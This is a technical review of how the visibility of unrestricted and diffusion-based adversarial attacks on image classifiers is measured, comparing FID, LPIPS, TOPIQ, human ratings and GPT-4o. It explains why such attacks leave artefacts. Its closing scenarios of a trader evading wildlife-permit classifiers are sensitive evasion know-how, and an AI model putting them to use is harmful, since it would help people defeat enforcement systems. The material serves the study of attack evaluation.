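LPIPS runs both pictures through a trained network, such as the classifier VGG, and compares the network's internal features. At each position in a layer, it takes the squared difference between the two lists of features, with a weight on each feature. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers. The weights were fitted to the judgments of people who chose which of two distorted image patches looked closer to an original, so LPIPS partly reflects how people perceive differences when they can see the original.

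TOPIQ also uses features from a neural network. The features that capture what a picture shows are used to pick out the local distortions that matter most. TOPIQ was trained on human scores of image quality, and a higher score means better quality.

FID compares one set of pictures with another. A network called Inception turns each picture into 2,048 numbers. FID summarises each set by the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of those numbers, then computes

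FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature this reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If real photographs have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and attacked ones have 0.5 and 1.5, the distance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A set in which half the pictures score −1 and the other half +1 would have a distance of zero, even if hardly any real photograph scores near either value.

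FID compares sets of pictures without matching each altered picture to its original. If an attack gives a dog a different but equally plausible collar, SSIM and LPIPS change but FID barely does, and a person who never saw the original would see nothing wrong. A small smear across the dog's face may barely change any of the three scores, but most people would notice it.

### How the 2021 competition scored its entries

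Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, describe a contest that used both automatic scores and human judges. About 100 teams made 3,007 submissions. In the first two stages, each team altered 5,000 ImageNet photographs and received the score

100 × ASR × √(1 − FID/200) × √(1 − 2(ℓ − 0.2)).

FID is capped at 200, and ℓ is LPIPS, raised to 0.2 if it is lower and capped at 0.7. An attack with a success rate of 80%, an FID of 50 and an LPIPS of 0.3 would score 62. The organisers included LPIPS mainly to stop contestants from submitting unrelated pictures found online, which may be why an LPIPS of up to 0.2 doesn't lower the score.

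Human ratings decided the final stage, which used another 5,000 photographs. Five annotators saw each successful attack image beside its original. If a majority voted that it no longer showed the same thing, it scored zero. Otherwise, its score was its average quality grade divided by 5. The highest grade was for images basically consistent with the original, and the next was for good images with a clearly identifiable object. Grading quality is a more lenient test than asking whether an image looks edited.

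The table shows the top five teams. The fourth column is the machine score divided by the success rate, which leaves only the part from FID and LPIPS.

| Team | Stage 2 success | Stage 2 machine score | Machine quality, out of 1 | Final human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 82.8% | 74.9 | 0.91 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 76.0% | 57.3 | 0.75 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 76.6% | 63.3 | 0.83 | 1,861 |
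| Advers | 80.0% | 66.3 | 0.83 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 80.0% | 56.4 | 0.70 | 1,805 |

The team with the best automatic score also won the final, but GoodAdv had a lower automatic quality score than Advers and received higher grades from people. In the final, Advers fooled the classifier with 95.5% of its pictures, so its 1,816 points work out at an average grade of 1.9 out of 5. GoodAdv must have averaged at least 2.1, even if all its pictures succeeded. Chen, Mao and colleagues credit its second place to good visual quality. Teams could change their methods between stages, so the comparison is suggestive rather than conclusive.

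Contestants also adapted to the scoring. The Advers team tried several kinds of attack in the first stage and chose one with an l-infinity limit because it had a higher machine score. DemiguiseWoo put LPIPS directly into its loss. The winner also used an l-infinity budget, choosing the smallest one that worked for each picture. Its attack was therefore restricted by the definition that Fazlija and colleagues use, although the contest was for unrestricted attacks.

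### From a low score to a claim of imperceptibility

Pan and colleagues write that IDATA "establishes a new benchmark for visual imperceptibility". They base this claim on FID, LPIPS and a few example pictures, with no human ratings. These are their figures for pictures made with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Pictures | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 57.8 | – |
| IDATA | 59.8 | 0.133 |
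| DiffAttack | 62.6 | 0.137 |
| ACA | 76.6 | 0.378 |
| PI-FGSM | 97.9 | 0.136 |

The untouched photographs have an FID of 57.8. It would be zero if the team had compared them with themselves, so the reference must be some other set of pictures. Only the increase over 57.8 reflects an attack's effect, and that increase is 2.0 for IDATA and 4.8 for DiffAttack. Nobody has shown that people can see the difference.

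The LPIPS column gives reason to doubt that a low value means people won't notice the changes. PI-FGSM has almost the same LPIPS as IDATA and DiffAttack, yet Pan and colleagues describe PI-FGSM's noise as visible. IDATA also minimises LPIPS as part of its loss, so its low value shows that the optimisation worked but is weaker evidence about what people notice than the same value would be for an attack that didn't use LPIPS.

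ACA's LPIPS is nearly three times DiffAttack's, but SCOOTER's raters found ACA's pictures slightly more real. Both results can hold because LPIPS measures how much a picture differs from the original, which the raters usually hadn't seen. ACA redraws the whole scene, so its pictures differ a lot from the originals. DiffAttack keeps the layout but often leaves over-smooth textures or damaged lettering, which people can spot without seeing the original.

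The two results also come from different pictures, because SCOOTER's attacks had to fool a robust classifier. But TOPIQ scores follow the same pattern on SCOOTER's own pictures, averaging 0.28 for ACA and 0.39 for DiffAttack.

ACA's worse FID needs another explanation, because FID doesn't pair pictures with originals. It can rise when the content of a whole set changes, for example if backgrounds become plainer, and a rater who sees one picture at a time can't easily notice that. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) compared 17 measures with human judgements of generated pictures and found that FID and other common measures failed to reflect how realistic people found the output of diffusion models. They recommend replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels.

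### Eight measures against SCOOTER's raters

Fazlija and colleagues followed that advice and computed eight measures on their attacked pictures. One was TOPIQ, and the other seven used DINOv2 features. Fréchet distance applies FID's formula to these features. Kernel distance and sliced Wasserstein distance also compare whole sets of pictures, but without reducing each set to an average and a covariance. Precision, recall, density and coverage count how often attacked and real pictures are close neighbours.

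To combine the measures, the team ranked the six attacks on each one and gave 5 points for first place down to 0 for last, for a maximum of 40. The table lists the attacks from least to most noticeable, based on the gap between people's ratings of real and attacked pictures. Each attack's success rate determines its number of pictures.

| Attack | Human gap | Pictures | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Kernel distance (lower is better) | TOPIQ (higher is better) | Combined score |
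|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 241 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 0.359 | 17 |
| ACA | 1.87 | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 | 0.278 | 11 |
| SemAdv | 1.98 | 421 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 0.458 | 21 |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 1,341 | 696 | 0.408 | 0.391 | 21 |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 914 | 548 | 0.074 | 0.299 | 19 |
| NCF | 2.72 | 2,735 | 147 | 0.067 | 0.346 | 31 |

NCF, the attack people noticed most easily, comes first by a wide margin, while ACA and AdvPP, which had the smallest gaps, come last. Fazlija and colleagues call this almost the opposite of the human ranking and find NCF's low Fréchet distance especially alarming because papers often rely on FID. Ranking the attacks by Fréchet distance exactly reverses the order of their average human ratings.

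### Do small sets explain the reversal?

A useless measure would give a random order, so an exact reversal suggests that something is biasing this one in the wrong direction. The cause may be the number of pictures, since AdvPP supplied 241 and NCF supplied more than 11 times as many.

Fréchet distances come out too high when there are few pictures. The version of DINOv2 that Stein and colleagues recommend describes each picture with 1,024 numbers, but a covariance matrix estimated from 241 pictures can show variation in at most 240 directions. Real photographs also vary in the other 784, and this missing variation increases the calculated distance. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) finds a large bias when the number of pictures is far below the square of the number of features, which here is about a million.

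A simplified case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the 1,024 features were independent, each with a variance of 1, and an attack changed nothing. The true distance from the population of real photographs would be zero, but the expected estimate would be about 1,090 from 241 pictures and about 100 from 2,735. The reported distances for AdvPP and NCF, 1,865 and 147, have a similar ratio. Real features are correlated and don't all have the same variance, so the estimates from this simplified case don't apply to them directly. Still, the difference in the number of pictures could account for most of NCF's lead over AdvPP on this measure.

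*Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proved that FID has no unbiased estimator and warned that unequal sample sizes can easily reverse a ranking by FID. Fazlija and colleagues used every available picture for each attack and don't discuss this effect.

One comparison is harder to explain by the number of pictures. cAdv has a lower Fréchet distance than DiffAttack and ACA even though it supplied fewer pictures, which should have raised its distance. People found cAdv easier to spot than either, so this looks like a real disagreement between the measure and the raters. However, *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) notes that the bias also depends on the generator, so the number of pictures may not fully determine the bias.

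The objection also applies to recall and coverage, which measure how much of the real set lies near some attacked picture. NCF's pictures include an altered version of 92% of the real photographs, and AdvPP's include only 8%, so both measures probably favour NCF simply because it succeeded more often. Without the Fréchet distance, NCF still leads the combined score with 26 points and ACA is still last with 9. Without recall and coverage as well, NCF and SemAdv tie at 16 points, AdvPP and DiffAttack have 13 each, ACA has 9 and cAdv has 8. NCF's clear lead therefore depends on three measures that give better scores to larger sets of pictures.

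Measures without the Fréchet distance's bias also agree poorly with human ratings. TOPIQ scores each picture separately, so the number of pictures doesn't bias its average, and ACA has the worst score. The usual estimator of kernel distance doesn't have the bias either, and by that measure DiffAttack and ACA are the two worst attacks, behind all three colour attacks. The rank correlation with the gaps in human ratings is 0.2 for kernel distance and 0.09 for TOPIQ. With only six attacks, neither can be distinguished from no relationship. The evidence supports the conclusion that these measures don't track people's ratings, but not the stronger claim that they rank attacks in reverse order.

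Correcting the Fréchet distances afterwards would be difficult. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) found that FID is nearly linear in 1/N, where N is the number of pictures. Researchers can therefore estimate FID for unlimited pictures by computing it at several sample sizes and extending the line to 1/N = 0. In the procedure as *ArtFID* (2022) describes it, the smallest sample is 5,000 pictures, more than any SCOOTER attack supplied. In a test on medical images in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026), extrapolating from 150 pictures closed only 36% of the gap to the full-sample value.

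A better check would be to draw 241 pictures from every attack, repeat the draw many times and compare the distances. The comparison should also include 241 untouched photographs, to show what an attack that changed nothing would score. Fazlija and colleagues have released the images, so anyone could do this without recruiting new raters. Equal sample sizes would remove the main unfairness but not all of the bias, since *Demystifying MMD GANs* gives examples where FID usually ranks two sets wrongly even when they are the same size.

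### One picture at a time

Ranking six attacks is a crude test, so Fazlija and colleagues also checked whether the measures' scores tracked human ratings of pictures from a single attack. They took 15 measures, including LPIPS, SSIM and TOPIQ, that compare a picture with its original, and correlated each measure's scores with the pictures' average human ratings.

TOPIQ matched the human ratings best overall. Its rank correlation with them was 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack, 0.14 for ACA, 0.13 for NCF, 0.10 for AdvPP and −0.06 for cAdv. A correlation of 0.27 means roughly that, for two random DiffAttack pictures, TOPIQ's scores and the human ratings rank the same one as more realistic about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is about 55% for ACA and about 53% for AdvPP.

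For the three diffusion attacks, no other measure beat TOPIQ. PieAPP, another network-based measure, was best for cAdv at 0.17, and PSNR, which depends only on pixel differences, was best for NCF at 0.15. SSIM had the lowest correlation of all 15 measures for SemAdv, at 0.07, probably because SSIM is usually computed on brightness, while SemAdv mostly changes hue and saturation.

Noise in the ratings explains part of this. Each rated DiffAttack or ACA picture received only a little over two ratings on average. The average of so few ratings is unreliable, which lowers the correlation even for a good measure. If two people's ratings of the same picture had a correlation of 0.3, perfectly reliable ratings would raise TOPIQ's correlation from 0.27 to about 0.38 for DiffAttack and from 0.14 to about 0.19 for ACA. But the correlation is lowest for AdvPP, at 0.10, even though its pictures received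 about ten ratings each. With only 241 pictures, that value could also easily be due to chance.

So the low correlations for DiffAttack and ACA may understate how well TOPIQ works, but nothing suggests that it could replace human raters. It is close to useless for AdvPP, which is the least noticeable of the six attacks and the kind for which a good automatic measure would be most valuable.

Fazlija and colleagues suggest using their more than 34,000 ratings to build a measure for this purpose. That seems worth trying, but attackers could then put the new measure into their losses, as IDATA does with LPIPS, so its developers would need to test it on attacks optimised against it.

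### GPT-4o as a judge

Fazlija and colleagues also tried replacing the human raters with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that takes images and text. They adapted the raters' instructions and asked for a single number from −2 to +2. GPT-4o rated each picture separately, including all 2,966 untouched photographs and all 6,924 successful attacks. At June 2025 prices, rating a full set of 2,966 pictures cost about $4.90, compared with about $293 for a human study.

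GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 96% of the untouched photographs, with an average of 1.81. The table shows its results for the attacks.

| Attack | Pictures rated negative | Average rating | GPT-4o's gap | Human gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 29% | 0.50 | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 61% | −0.63 | 2.44 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | 89% | −0.91 | 2.71 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 89% | −1.51 | 3.32 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 90% | −1.41 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
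| NCF | 95% | −1.50 | 3.31 | 2.72 |

GPT-4o is reliable at detecting individual pictures from four attacks, mediocre for ACA and poor for AdvPP. Its average rating for AdvPP's pictures was positive, while people's was negative. Fazlija and colleagues therefore recommend it only as a first screen. An attack whose pictures GPT-4o flags nine times out of ten will almost certainly fail to fool people too, but an attack that GPT-4o misses may still look edited to them.

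GPT-4o's average ratings, however, put the three least noticeable attacks in the same order as people's do, and the rank correlation between the two sets of gaps is 0.83. A random order of six attacks would agree that well only about 3% of the time. Even AdvPP's gap of 1.31 is far above the tolerance of 0.2 that SCOOTER allows. GPT-4o therefore estimated how noticeable an attack is on average much better than any of the eight measures did, provided that researchers compare its ratings of attacked pictures with its ratings of real ones.

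GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its failure to flag most AdvPP pictures is weak evidence of what current vision-language models would miss. Researchers could use the released images and ratings to run the same test on a newer model, or on a detector built to recognise AI-generated pictures. Such a detector might react to traces of the diffusion model that people can't see, so even a perfect detection rate wouldn't show that an attack is visible to people.

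## Why fooling a classifier does not make an image look untouched

People noticed all the attacks in SCOOTER, including the three that make their pictures with a diffusion model. Attackers had turned to such models partly to avoid this. Chen and colleagues argue that diffusion models tend to produce natural-looking images, which suits an attack that has to go unnoticed, and that denoising removes the fine noise that gives pixel attacks away. Written out in steps, the argument is:

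1. A good generative model produces realistic pictures.
2. The attack changes only the model's latent, so its result is still a picture that the model can produce.
3. The attacked picture therefore looks realistic, and people won't notice that anyone has altered it.

The same reasoning applies to attacks on a GAN's latent. Each step goes further than the evidence supports, but the reasoning is a sensible starting point and probably explains why diffusion attacks don't leave the grainy noise of PI-FGSM.

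### Realistic generators leave traces

A generator can produce images that are realistic overall and still get small details wrong. Stable Diffusion compresses each patch of 8 by 8 pixels, which holds 192 colour values, into four numbers. That is plenty for a patch of sky, but a letter 8 pixels high fits into roughly one patch, so the decoder has to rebuild its shape from four numbers and the neighbouring patches. A line of such lettering may cover 2% of the picture, so errors in it hardly change an average over the whole image, but anyone who tries to read the lettering will see them.

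A generated picture can also look too clean. Fazlija and colleagues judge attacked pictures against their source, and many ImageNet photographs are old, grainy or badly lit, so a picture that is cleaner than its source can fail. Pan and colleagues found a steamed bun too crisp in the output of four diffusion attacks. That bun might look fine in an advertisement but still stand out among snapshots from 2005.

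Stable Diffusion was trained on an enormous collection of captioned pictures, and it can make watercolours, computer renderings and heavily filtered photographs. An attacked picture can therefore look edited and still be well within the range of what the model can produce.

The argument from realism does not apply to some GAN attacks, because their generators learned to make perturbations to add to a photograph, not photographs themselves. Chen and colleagues compared several of these attacks with DiffAttack. The GAN attacks changed no colour value by more than 10 out of 255, yet their FID was between 90 and 247, compared with 63 to 64 for DiffAttack and 58 for untouched photographs.

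### Optimisation can leave the model's usual range

A diffusion model learns to denoise latents like those it was trained on. An attacker's search for a latent that fools a classifier can end at one unlike those, even if each change is small.

At full noise, the values in a typical latent behave like independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an attack moves each of 3,136 values by 0.1, up or down depending on the gradient, no single value looks odd. The change shows up in the total when each value is multiplied by +1 if the attack raised it and by −1 if the attack lowered it. For ordinary noise and a fixed set of signs, this total averages 0, with a standard deviation of √3,136 = 56. The attack adds 3,136 × 0.1 = 313.6, or 5.6 standard deviations. Ordinary noise would give a total that far above average about once in 90 million draws.

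This is a simplification, because the signs depend partly on the starting latent, and an unusual latent doesn't always give a bad picture. But it shows why a limit on each value is a weak guarantee. ACA's limit in SCOOTER was 0.1. Jiang and colleagues allow up to 0.4 in APA, which would be 22 standard deviations if every value reached the limit.

Collins and colleagues ran into this problem while developing NatADiff. After they averaged the classifier's output over transformed copies of the image, guidance alone failed to produce the kind of picture they wanted. They suspect that when sampling starts too far from any natural picture that the classifier gets wrong, the guidance pushes the sample away from natural pictures. NatADiff therefore also steers towards the border between two classes and repeats some steps to repair damage.

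The repairs did not always work. When the attack used ViT-H's gradients and a random wrong label, its pictures had an Inception Score of only 15.3, compared with 26.0 for ResNet-50 and 27.7 for Inception v3. Yet they fooled the eight other classifiers 70.0% of the time on average, compared with 51.8% for ResNet-50 and 49.8% for Inception v3. Collins and colleagues attribute the low score and some of the success to visible artefacts. Leaving the model's usual range made this attack look stronger, because classifiers also fail on damaged pictures.

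### A realistic picture can still look edited

An image can look realistic overall and still have parts that don't match. For example, a grainy photograph of a dog on a lawn might show the dog with a perfectly smooth coat. The smooth coat and the grainy lawn are each realistic, but one camera would not normally record both in the same shot. A diffusion attack can easily cause this mismatch because it changes some regions more than others.

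The frequency analysis behind IDATA helps explain which parts of a picture change. Pan and colleagues reconstructed pictures from either the coarse or the fine part of partly noisy latents. The coarse part preserved the layout at every depth they showed, but the fine part, which holds local texture, soon became meaningless as the depth increased.

One reason follows from the noising formula. Natural pictures vary much more at coarse scales than at fine ones, while the noise is equally strong at both. If the clean latent has variance v at some scale, the ratio of picture variance to noise variance at that scale is ᾱ · v / (1 − ᾱ). The table uses invented variances of 10 for coarse structure and 0.1 for fine detail.

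| ᾱ | Coarse: picture relative to noise | Fine: picture relative to noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

At ᾱ = 0.5, noise hides the image's texture, but the layout is still clear. At 0.01, noise hides the layout too. DDIM inversion adds no random noise, so the detail isn't strictly lost. It is encoded in values that look like noise, but this encoding is fragile, and when an attacker changes the values, the model has to generate some of the detail again.

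### Matching causes to artefacts

Fazlija and colleagues describe what each attack's images look like but mostly don't explain why they look that way. The point at which each attack intervenes suggests some likely causes.

DiffAttack's shallow inversion and self-attention term both help preserve an image's layout, but fine texture has much less protection. A denoiser learns to minimise squared error, and when several textures are possible, the guess with the lowest expected error is their average. If a value is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, the best guess is 0.5, so the texture comes out flatter. Many small denoising steps let the model settle on one texture, but DiffAttack takes only five large ones. This would explain the unrealistically smooth surfaces that Fazlija and colleagues found. For the same reason, denoising that removes an attack's noise can also remove a photograph's natural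 grain.

The damage to lettering probably starts with the compression into 8-by-8 patches, and the attack makes it worse by changing the few numbers that encode each letter. When Chen and colleagues used a mask to confine DiffAttack's changes, the writing on a hot-air balloon came out better, which suggests the attack causes at least some of the damage.

AdvPP sharpens edges and deforms things in the background. Its measure of distance comes from a generative model that learned which changes preserve an image's meaning. Bending a fence behind a dog preserves that meaning, so it may barely increase the measured distance. The sharpening is harder to explain. AdvPP pushes the image towards the wrong label through the last denoising steps, when fine detail forms, and stronger edges may be an easy way to change a classifier's answer. Someone could test this by turning the guidance off for the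 last few steps and checking whether the edges soften.

ACA starts from a latent close to pure noise, where a small change can alter the whole scene, including its layout. This would explain why its pictures only vaguely resemble the photographs they came from. The abstract objects and sparse backgrounds may mean that the latent has left its usual range, since the model can draw detailed scenes from ordinary noise.

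IDATA avoids some of these problems by changing only the coarse part of the latent, which gives smoother patterns and a lower LPIPS. But smooth changes can still be easy to see. NCF often spreads strong colour across the entire picture, and cAdv adds distinctive patches of it. These are mostly coarse changes, and SCOOTER's raters found them the easiest to spot. Restricting an attack to low frequencies removes grain but leaves other clues, such as odd colours and altered shapes. People would need to rate IDATA's pictures to establish whether those clues are faint enough to go unnoticed.

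### Rating reconstructions without an attack

Most of these explanations depend on how much of the damage comes from the model and how much from the attack, which SCOOTER can't separate. A study could do so by preparing six versions of each photograph:

- the original;
- the original resized to the attack's resolution;
- a version that has only gone through the encoder and decoder;
- a version that has also gone through inversion and denoising, with no attack;
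- the same reconstruction after random changes to the latent, as large as the attack's;
- the attacked picture.

Each rater should see only one version of any photograph, with all six kinds mixed in one session. If each kind had its own session, the averages would be hard to compare, because SCOOTER's raters gave real photographs lower scores when the attack they were looking for was subtle. The study should also use only photographs on which the attack succeeded, so that every version starts from the same scenes.

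Suppose, as an invented example, that the average ratings were 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and −1.4. Of the total drop of 2.4 points, resizing would account for 0.1, the encoder and decoder for 0.2, inversion and denoising for 0.3, and random disturbance for 0.2. The remaining 1.6 points would come from choosing the changes to fool a classifier, so the attacker should work on the attack. If the average had already dropped to −1.0 for the unattacked reconstruction, a better diffusion model would help more.

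The reconstruction would also show the best rating an attack through the same model is likely to get. If people rate the reconstruction more than 0.2 (SCOOTER's tolerance) below the original, even an attack that changes the image very little will probably fail SCOOTER's test.

Jiang and colleagues ran part of this control for APA, but with classifiers and similarity scores instead of human raters. They found that the model nearly reproduces a photograph from a noisy latent that the attack has not altered, so the attack probably caused ACA's abstract redrawing. DiffAttack's smooth textures and damaged lettering could come from either the attack or the model.

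### Whether success and visibility trade off

Fazlija and colleagues conclude that neither an attack's success rate nor its transfer to other classifiers correlates with how real its pictures look. The table lists their six main attacks by how real their pictures look, starting with the most real. The third column is the average number of standard classifiers, out of four, that a picture fooled. The last column is the rank correlation, within each attack, between that number and a picture's realness rating. A negative value means that pictures that fool more classifiers tend to look more modified.

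| Attack | Success on robust ResNet-50 | Standard classifiers fooled | Correlation within the attack (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.46 | −0.06 (−0.18 to 0.07) |
| SemAdv | 14.2% | 0.14 | 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.16) |
| ACA | 42.8% | 2.72 | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.43 | −0.16 (−0.21 to −0.10) |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.71 | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.14) |
| NCF | 92.2% | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.07 to 0.02) |

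The correlations in the last column are small. DiffAttack's is the strongest and is clearly negative, but if you pick two DiffAttack pictures at random, the one that fools more classifiers looks more modified only about 55% of the time.

Across the six attacks, however, higher success rates tend to go with lower average realness (rank correlation −0.83). AdvPP succeeds least often and its images look the most real, while NCF is the opposite on both counts. Fazlija and colleagues use these two attacks to illustrate a lack of correlation, although they also describe a trade-off in which NCF succeeds but is noticed.

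Six attacks are too few to show whether the correlation is real. A random order would give one at least this strong, positive or negative, about 6% of the time. Using the gap between real and attacked pictures instead of the average rating weakens the correlation to −0.71, a strength that would arise by chance about 14% of the time. Including GA-DMI-FSA, the attack from the seventh study, strengthens the original correlation to −0.89, but that attack had no access to the classifier it targeted, so its low success rate isn't comparable with the others.

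The success rates and the within-attack correlations can both be right, because a correlation within one attack doesn't measure a loss of realness that all of its pictures share. In an invented example, two attacks each produce four pictures. The gentle attack's pictures have realness ratings of 0, 0, −1 and −1, and fool 0, 2, 0 and 2 classifiers. The strong attack's pictures have ratings of −1, −1, −2 and −2, and fool 2, 4, 2 and 4. Within each attack, realness is unrelated to the number of classifiers fooled, but on average the strong attack's pictures fool two more classifiers and are rated one point less real.

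The two findings also involve different classifiers. The −0.83 correlation is with success on the robust ResNet-50, whereas the per-picture figures measure transfer to standard networks. Across the six attacks, realness correlates at only −0.37 with the average number of standard classifiers fooled, and at −0.09 if realness is measured by the gap instead of the average rating. These correlations are weak mainly because ACA's pictures transfer far better than NCF's and also look more real. So if there is a trade-off here, it is between looking real and fooling the robust ResNet-50.

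Some of that apparent trade-off could come from which photographs each attack succeeded on. AdvPP's 241 successes may be the photographs that needed the least change, while NCF's 2,735 include nearly all the difficult ones. If so, AdvPP's ratings leave out the photographs it would have had to change most. Comparing ratings only for photographs on which both attacks succeeded would remove this advantage. The published data allow that comparison, although few ratings per picture would remain.

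Changing one setting of a single attack gives cleaner evidence. In the paired test by Zhang and colleagues, a stronger setting of AdvPP fooled the classifier more often but people less often. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with automatic scores. When they removed the parts of DiffAttack that preserve an image's structure, the average accuracy of ten other classifiers on images made to fool VGG-19 fell from 38.2% to 25.5%, but LPIPS, which measures perceptual difference, rose from 0.150 to 0.279. They also describe inversion depth as a trade-off, because a shallow inversion leaves the attack too little room to change the image.

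Some visible changes do not make an attack stronger, though. Pan and colleagues found that strengthening IDATA's text guidance generally raised LPIPS while transfer stayed about the same. Increasing the weight on the LPIPS penalty generally lowered LPIPS, but transfer was best at a moderate weight, so a moderate penalty improved both compared with a weak one. A better method can also improve both. When Chen and colleagues compared changing pixels directly with changing them through the diffusion model, the diffusion version transferred better and had a lower LPIPS, 0.125 against 0.154. An attacker therefore faces a trade-off between transfer and visible change only after making the easy improvements.

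### Whether it matters if people notice

Fazlija and colleagues count a picture as an unrestricted adversarial example only if it looks unmodified, so an attack that people notice has failed. But Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that many real attackers don't need an inconspicuous change. The judging rule in Brown and colleagues' contest doesn't cover edits, although Fazlija and colleagues list the contest among the works that informally require edits to go unnoticed.

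Whether visible changes matter depends on who sees the picture and what they do if they become suspicious. Suppose a reptile trader must upload one photograph of each shipment to a permit system. A classifier sorts the animals into protected and unprotected species, and an officer checks one picture in 50, chosen at random. The trader alters photographs of a protected lizard so that the classifier labels it unprotected. If the trader does this for 50 shipments, the chance that the officer sees at least one altered picture is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

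The officer will recognise the lizard and see that the label is wrong. If the photograph looks untouched, the obvious explanation is a classifier error, and the officer may just correct the label. Visible repainting would give the officer a reason to suspect fraud and check the other 49 shipments. The trader therefore needs the changes to go unnoticed, but SCOOTER's evidence suggests that none of the tested attacks reliably achieves this.

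Now suppose the trader advertises a protected parrot on a website where a classifier blocks such listings and staff look only at the ones that users report. Buyers have to recognise the parrot, but they have no reason to report a photograph for looking edited, and many honest sellers use filters. If the classifier blocks one picture, the trader can upload another. An attack as conspicuous as NCF might be enough here, so SCOOTER's realness ratings are of little use for judging the risk.

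Even this trader needs the parrot to remain recognisable, and a colour attack can easily prevent that. Chen and colleagues tested NCF on photographs of cars and of birds, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. It reduced the average accuracy of two other classifiers from 75.4% to 42.2% on the cars and from 78.6% to 18.3% on the birds. They say accuracy fell further on the birds mainly because colour distinguishes many of the species, such as the clay-colored sparrow. Recolouring such a bird can remove the feature that identifies it, so some of NCF's extra successes are pictures that no longer show the right species, and a buyer looking for that species might not recognise it either.
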